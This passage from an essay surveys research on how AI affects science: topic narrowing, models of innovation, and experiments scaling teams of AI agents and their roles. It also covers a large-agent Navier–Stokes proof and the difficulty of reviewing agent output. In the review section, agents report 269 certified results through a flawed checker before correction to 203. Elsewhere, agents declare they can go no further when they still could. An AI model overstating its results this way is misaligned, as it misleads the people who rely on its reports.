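Qianyue Hao and colleagues found signs of this in the natural sciences. An early version of their work, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), covered 67.9 million papers in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the version published in 2026 found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while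 the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%.

AI is unlikely to explain all of the threefold difference, because productive scientists with good data and large laboratories may be more likely to adopt AI. The narrowing is also modest. But if scientists write many more papers on a slightly smaller range of topics, they are more likely to repeat one another's work, which would lower the duplication parameter, λ. James Evans, a co-author, told sciencenews.dk, in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that scientists who don't use AI are working on a wider set of problems, and that excluding them would be "tragic". He thinks funding and policy could counteract the narrowing, for instance by paying for new data.

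AlphaFold had the opposite effect on the direction of research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structures were known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. This comparison is better evidence of cause than one between scientists who do and don't use AI, although part of the relative rise could come from researchers leaving the second group. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had shifted the same way.

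The contrast suggests that the effect depends on what the AI supplies. A tool that only analyses existing data is most useful where there is a lot of it, whereas AlphaFold provided information about proteins researchers had known little about.

### Filtering and competition

AI can also narrow research by leaving out useful work from other fields. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used on highways to stop cars from skidding on water. An AI tool that selects reading for highway engineers might discard work on runways as irrelevant.

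In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge before people use it to produce new ideas. If x is the amount of knowledge left after this filtering, each researcher's productivity is

f(x) = F · exp(a · ln(x/x₀) − b · (ln(x/x₀))²),

where F and x₀ are constants, a is how strongly knowledge helps people find ideas, and b is how strongly too much of it overwhelms them. Productivity first rises with x and then falls. With a and b both at 4, it peaks when x is about 1.65 times x₀.

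Faster AI progress can help people who have too much to read, but in the model's "AI trap", just below the peak, it leaves people with less knowledge when they could still use more. In one case inside the trap, with a and b at 4 and typical values for people's patience and attitude to risk, each researcher becomes about 3% less productive if AI's yearly rate of improvement rises from 1.5% to 1.8%.

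Yet the economy's long-run growth rate also rises from 1.5% to 1.8%. Growth in this model depends on how fast AI can condense the growing stock of knowledge. The trap makes researchers less productive, but society makes up for this by employing more of them. The share of people in research rises from 39% to 49%, far higher than in any real economy. The model also assumes that only people can create new ideas, which is hard to accept now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

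Bazzichi and colleagues raise a similar worry without assuming that AI discards anything. They build on Weitzman's view of research as combining existing ideas, and ask whether firms will combine similar ideas or distant ones. Distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more when they do. AI makes every combination more likely to succeed, especially distant ones. But it also helps rivals, so a successful firm has less time to profit before someone replaces its product. This reduces the payoff from distant combinations more, because they open up more opportunities for rivals.

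Suppose firms discount future profits at 5% a year. A project's expected value is its chance of success times its yearly profit, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly rate at which rivals replace the product.

| Project | Chance of success | Profit per year | Replacement rate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near combination, little AI | 50% | $10 million | 2% | $71 million |
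| Distant combination, little AI | 45% | $15 million | 4% | $75 million |
| Near combination, much AI | 60% | $10 million | 20% | $24 million |
| Distant combination, much AI | 57% | $15 million | 40% | $19 million |

The distant combination is the better choice when the firm has little AI, but with much more AI the firm does better to stay close to what it knows, even though AI has improved the distant combination's chances more.

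In the main simulation, firms choose more and more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then turn back towards nearer ones. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because smaller innovations arrive more often. In another simulation, where distant innovations are more valuable and create more openings for rivals, firms turn back when AI does only about 25% of the tasks, and growth starts to slow at about 70%.

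The result holds only if distant innovations create more openings for rivals than near ones do. Otherwise, AI would always lead firms in the model towards more distant combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection for inventors could also encourage more ambitious research. Their simulations use chosen values instead of estimates from data, so the 80% and 25% figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

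Other models predict a different order of events. In the economist Joshua Gans's work, which Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, AI of limited ability makes it easier for scientists to fill gaps between things people already know, so they do more of that. They turn to more novel research only when AI is very capable, which is at about the stage when the firms in the other model become more cautious.

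## Do groups of AI agents gain from numbers and from specialised roles?

In studies of migrants, cities and growing professions, the effect of adding people is hard to isolate, because the newcomers differ from the people already there and tend to go where the work looks promising. AI agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can set any number of identical agents to work on the same problem. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all the experiments so far use problems that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster, so they cover only part of what scientists do.

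Researchers have varied the number of agents in two ways. Some divide a fixed budget among more agents, to see whether splitting up the work is worthwhile in itself. Others give each extra agent its own budget, to see how much more a larger total effort achieves.

### One agent or several for the same money

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four at the same total cost of $20 or $40 a run. The single agent spent the whole budget in one long session. In one four-agent setup, the agents split the budget and couldn't see one another's work. In the other, they could see one another's solutions, and the researchers wiped the team's memory three times during the run, each time restarting it from its best solution so far. The figures are averages of three runs.

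| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle (score) | 795,000 | 964,000 (+21%) | 1,103,000 (+39%) |
| Grid puzzle (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 (+10%) | 80.8 (+26%) |
| Program for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 (−14%) | 1,097 (−23%) |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 (no gain) | 0.961 (−2%) |

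Over the second half of the budget, the four separate agents improved by only 1.2% on the rectangle puzzle and 2.4% on the chip program, though they kept improving on the grid puzzle. As sessions got longer, agents made smaller changes and reasoned less. On the chip program, single agents spent about two thirds of their money on turns that produced no new solution, and nearly all of those turns ended with the agent saying it could go no further. One agent said this at 1,710 cycles but later got down to 1,644.

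Restarting helped even an agent working alone. When Tan and colleagues let runs that had stalled on the rectangle puzzle continue, the single agent gained 1.6% and the team 1.4%. When they restarted the runs instead, the single agent gained 4.5% and the team 9.2%, although the team spent more than four times as much. Some of the advantage of four agents over one may therefore come from working in four short sessions instead of one long one, which a single agent could also do.

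Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, tested up to 15 agents on much larger budgets. An "Advisor" agent assigns experiments to "Workers", and every agent starts each round with a fresh memory. On the same chip program, 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers with the same total budget all reached results between 1,107 and 1,113 cycles, but 15 Workers took 14.8 hours and one took 98.1. One Worker did best on one of four software-rewriting tasks, three Workers did best on another, and seven did best on the other two. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

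On the chip program, 15 times as many Workers therefore made progress 6.6 times as fast, which implies a duplication parameter, λ, of about 0.7, close to the usual value of 0.75. But the shortfall arose because the 15 Workers together got through only 6.6 times as much text an hour as one did, perhaps because they had to wait for one another between rounds. Duplication does not explain it, since they made about as much progress as one Worker for a given amount of text. After a quarter of the budget, the group was well behind, at 1,325 cycles against the single Worker's 1,151, so a shorter experiment would have made large groups look worse.

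### When every agent brings its own budget

*Agensh* (2026) comes close to the test Trammell proposed for finding when extra researchers stop helping. Groups of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The version written by a single agent passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Each doubling of the group up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4. Large groups also worked faster. After half an hour, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests, which a single agent had not managed after two hours.

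In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), increasing the number of agents from one to 16 raised the score on a set of difficult search questions from 38% to 65%. On a set of software repairs, scores levelled off after eight agents, probably because the remaining repairs were too hard for the model, however many agents worked on them.

The gains from adding agents were smaller in physical work. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) paired each agent with a two-armed robot and had the agents develop ways of controlling it. Eight pairs learned to push a T-shaped block into place in about two hours, while one pair needed five hours. Eight pairs learned to put pins into holes in about 40 minutes, while one pair needed more than 90. Eight times as many agents and robots therefore made progress a little over twice as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4.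 Agents in the larger group spent more of their time coordinating by reading one another's work, which left each robot idle for longer.

Agents that work separately gain from numbers mainly because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks and kept the best result. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N agents scores on average

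μ + a_N · σ,

where a_N is 0 for one agent, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Every tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Wang and colleagues also tried teams of ten, whose members shared a forum. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then gives these results:

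| Arrangement | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 agent | 52.1 |
| 10 separate agents | 70.3 |
| 100 separate agents | 81.7 |
| 1,000 separate agents | 90.3 |
| 10 teams of ten | 92.1 |

A hundred agents in teams should therefore do slightly better than a thousand working alone. The formula is only a rough guide, since it wrongly predicted which arrangement would win on three of the 12 tasks. In the actual runs, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. The ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and it also did worse than a single team of 64. A single team makes only one attempt, however large it is, and its members may converge on the same approach, as people did in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups.

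Small teams of agents can gain a lot from communication. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), three agents that shared their findings solved as many puzzle games as 13 separate agents, and five solved as many as 33. This comparison exaggerates any increasing returns to team size, because separate agents add less and less as their number grows, so 33 of them solve far fewer than two and a half times as many games as 13.

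### Assigned tasks and specialised roles

The communicating agents in the last two experiments had no assigned roles, and agents that choose their own work can easily choose the same task. Zhang and colleagues traced a run of another system, in which agents shared notes while rewriting a program in a low-level language. Two agents added the same feature two minutes apart, with nearly identical code. After both noticed the overlap, one posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other did not see it in time, so they duplicated that feature too.

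The same thing happened in Zhang and colleagues' own system when they withheld the Advisor's assignments. At one point in each of three runs, all three Workers independently chose to add the same feature, as one would fear from identical copies with the same information.

Withholding the assignments reduced progress by 10.5% to 84% in four comparisons, each based on three runs. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the text the system processed, so coordination took little computation. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work. They used a small model, which may have assigned work poorly. Central direction probably helps only if the manager has a good view of the evidence and can use it.

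*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave agents specialised roles. Every agent worked on the whole problem, but each had a profile with its own preferred research direction, background knowledge and procedures. Groups of four agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips under three arrangements: working separately, sharing findings, or sharing findings and having roles. The comparison covered four programs and two models, but one of the eight combinations failed under every arrangement.

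In the other seven, sharing with roles always produced the fastest program. Its running time was 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than with separate agents and 1.3% to 33.9% shorter than with sharing alone. Sharing alone produced a faster program than separate agents in five cases but a slower one in the other two, by 13% and 31%.

If the three arrangements were equally good, roles would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of winning all seven comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The smallest gains could still be chance, because Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs. It is also unclear whether specialisation caused the gains. The profiles contained knowledge and procedures that might have helped any agent, so a fairer test would give all that material to every member of a group without roles.

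Whether roles help probably depends on the task. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, tested this with simple optimisation programs instead of language models. Groups of two to 16 agents divided 32 numbers among themselves and adjusted them to raise a common score. Specialists could take account of only a few other agents' choices, while generalists could take account of many. Groups of generalists did better at generating new solutions, choosing between alternatives and coordinating interdependent decisions. Groups of specialists with a few generalists to mediate between them did better at negotiating, which meant balancing competing aims.

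The result also depended on how widely each agent could search. When an agent could move each of its numbers by up to 10% of the full range in one step, groups of pure specialists scored 6.7% higher than groups of pure generalists. When it could move them by only 0.1%, the generalists scored 7.3% higher. Considering other agents' choices helps an agent find the right direction for a small step, but in a wide search it adds too many possibilities to try. All these agents were equally skilled, so the experiment is about dividing attention and provides little evidence about the value of human specialists' deep knowledge.

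### Why would identical copies specialise?

In Becker and Murphy's model, identical workers gain from specialising because each then learns more about their own task. Copies of an AI model have much less to gain this way because they are already trained.

Copies can still differ in their context, which is the text an agent works from, including its instructions, files and the record of its work so far. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained up to nine copies of one model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive that hired the others and described their roles. One copy was a data engineer and another an analyst only because their contexts differed.

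An agent's context is limited, much like Hidalgo's personbyte, and filling it with other agents' work can make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues let every Worker read the whole record of the research, the chip program finished at 1,336 cycles in a single run, compared with an average of 1,112 over three runs when each Worker saw only what its own task needed. But an agent can clear its context and switch to another speciality at once, whereas a chemist would need years to become a physicist.

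Copies also divide work to save time. Zarov and colleagues' organisation scored 39.0% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, against 23.8% for a single copy. Across a wider set of tests, a single copy allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, but took roughly three times as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from more thinking, and dividing up the work mainly saved time. When the work needs equipment, as with Xiao and colleagues' robots, several agents can also use several machines at once.

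Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. A reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning, or that runs on another company's model, is more likely to notice an error than another copy that has read the same material.

Zarov and colleagues' training gives some evidence that roles are useful even among copies. They rewarded the organisation only for its joint result. During training, the share of opening plans that separated building from testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%, while the share that split the product into components fell from 71% to 36%. On software projects, the share of hires who led other agents rose from about 1% to 11%. However, the system required the chief executive to give each agent it hired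 a role, so the experiment shows which roles worked better but not whether copies would have invented them. Two other models without this training each did worse as an organisation than alone on 12 of 16 tests.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The best-known result from a large group of agents is in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the run began after word of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge reached OpenAI. OpenAI denies that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool influenced the result.

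This success shows that a very large group of agents can solve a famous problem, but not that the group needed to be so large. Suppose, to simplify, that the agents worked independently. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of finding the proof, 44 agents would have had a 99% chance of success. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, all 10,000 would have had only a 63% chance. One success would be unsurprising in either case, but in the first case nearly all the agents would have been unnecessary. Companies are also more likely to announce a large run that succeeds than one that fails.

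Much smaller groups have produced important mathematics too. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster and Alpöge used commercially available agents to prove blowup for two related systems of equations, and posted the proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. In August 2026, an Anthropic model that coordinated about 60 agents greatly improved on the best partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Because these results involved different problems and different models, they don't show how many agents the Navier–Stokes proof needed either. Finding out would take repeated runs of one model on one problem with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. By one outside estimate, the OpenAI run would have cost an ordinary customer several million dollars, so a full set of such runs would be expensive.

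### More results than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave agents a topic or a whole field and access to papers and software, and told them to make progress and not stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, and eight proposed programmes of laboratory research.

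Checking these 53 items at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too few. Even at that rate, if the agents produced everything in four working weeks, keeping up with them would take eight full-time reviewers.

They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they did not check everything, so nobody yet knows how much of the material is correct, new and useful. One episode shows why results should be reviewed before they are counted. The agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and after repairs and a fresh run the figure fell to 203.

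Agents can therefore do some of the reviewing. Human reviewers are not especially reliable either. In controlled trials, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Computers can check formal proofs, but someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what the paper claims. If people insist on checking every result themselves, more agents will mostly add to the results waiting to be checked. The eight laboratory programmes faced a longer wait, because nobody had yet carried out any of the experiments.
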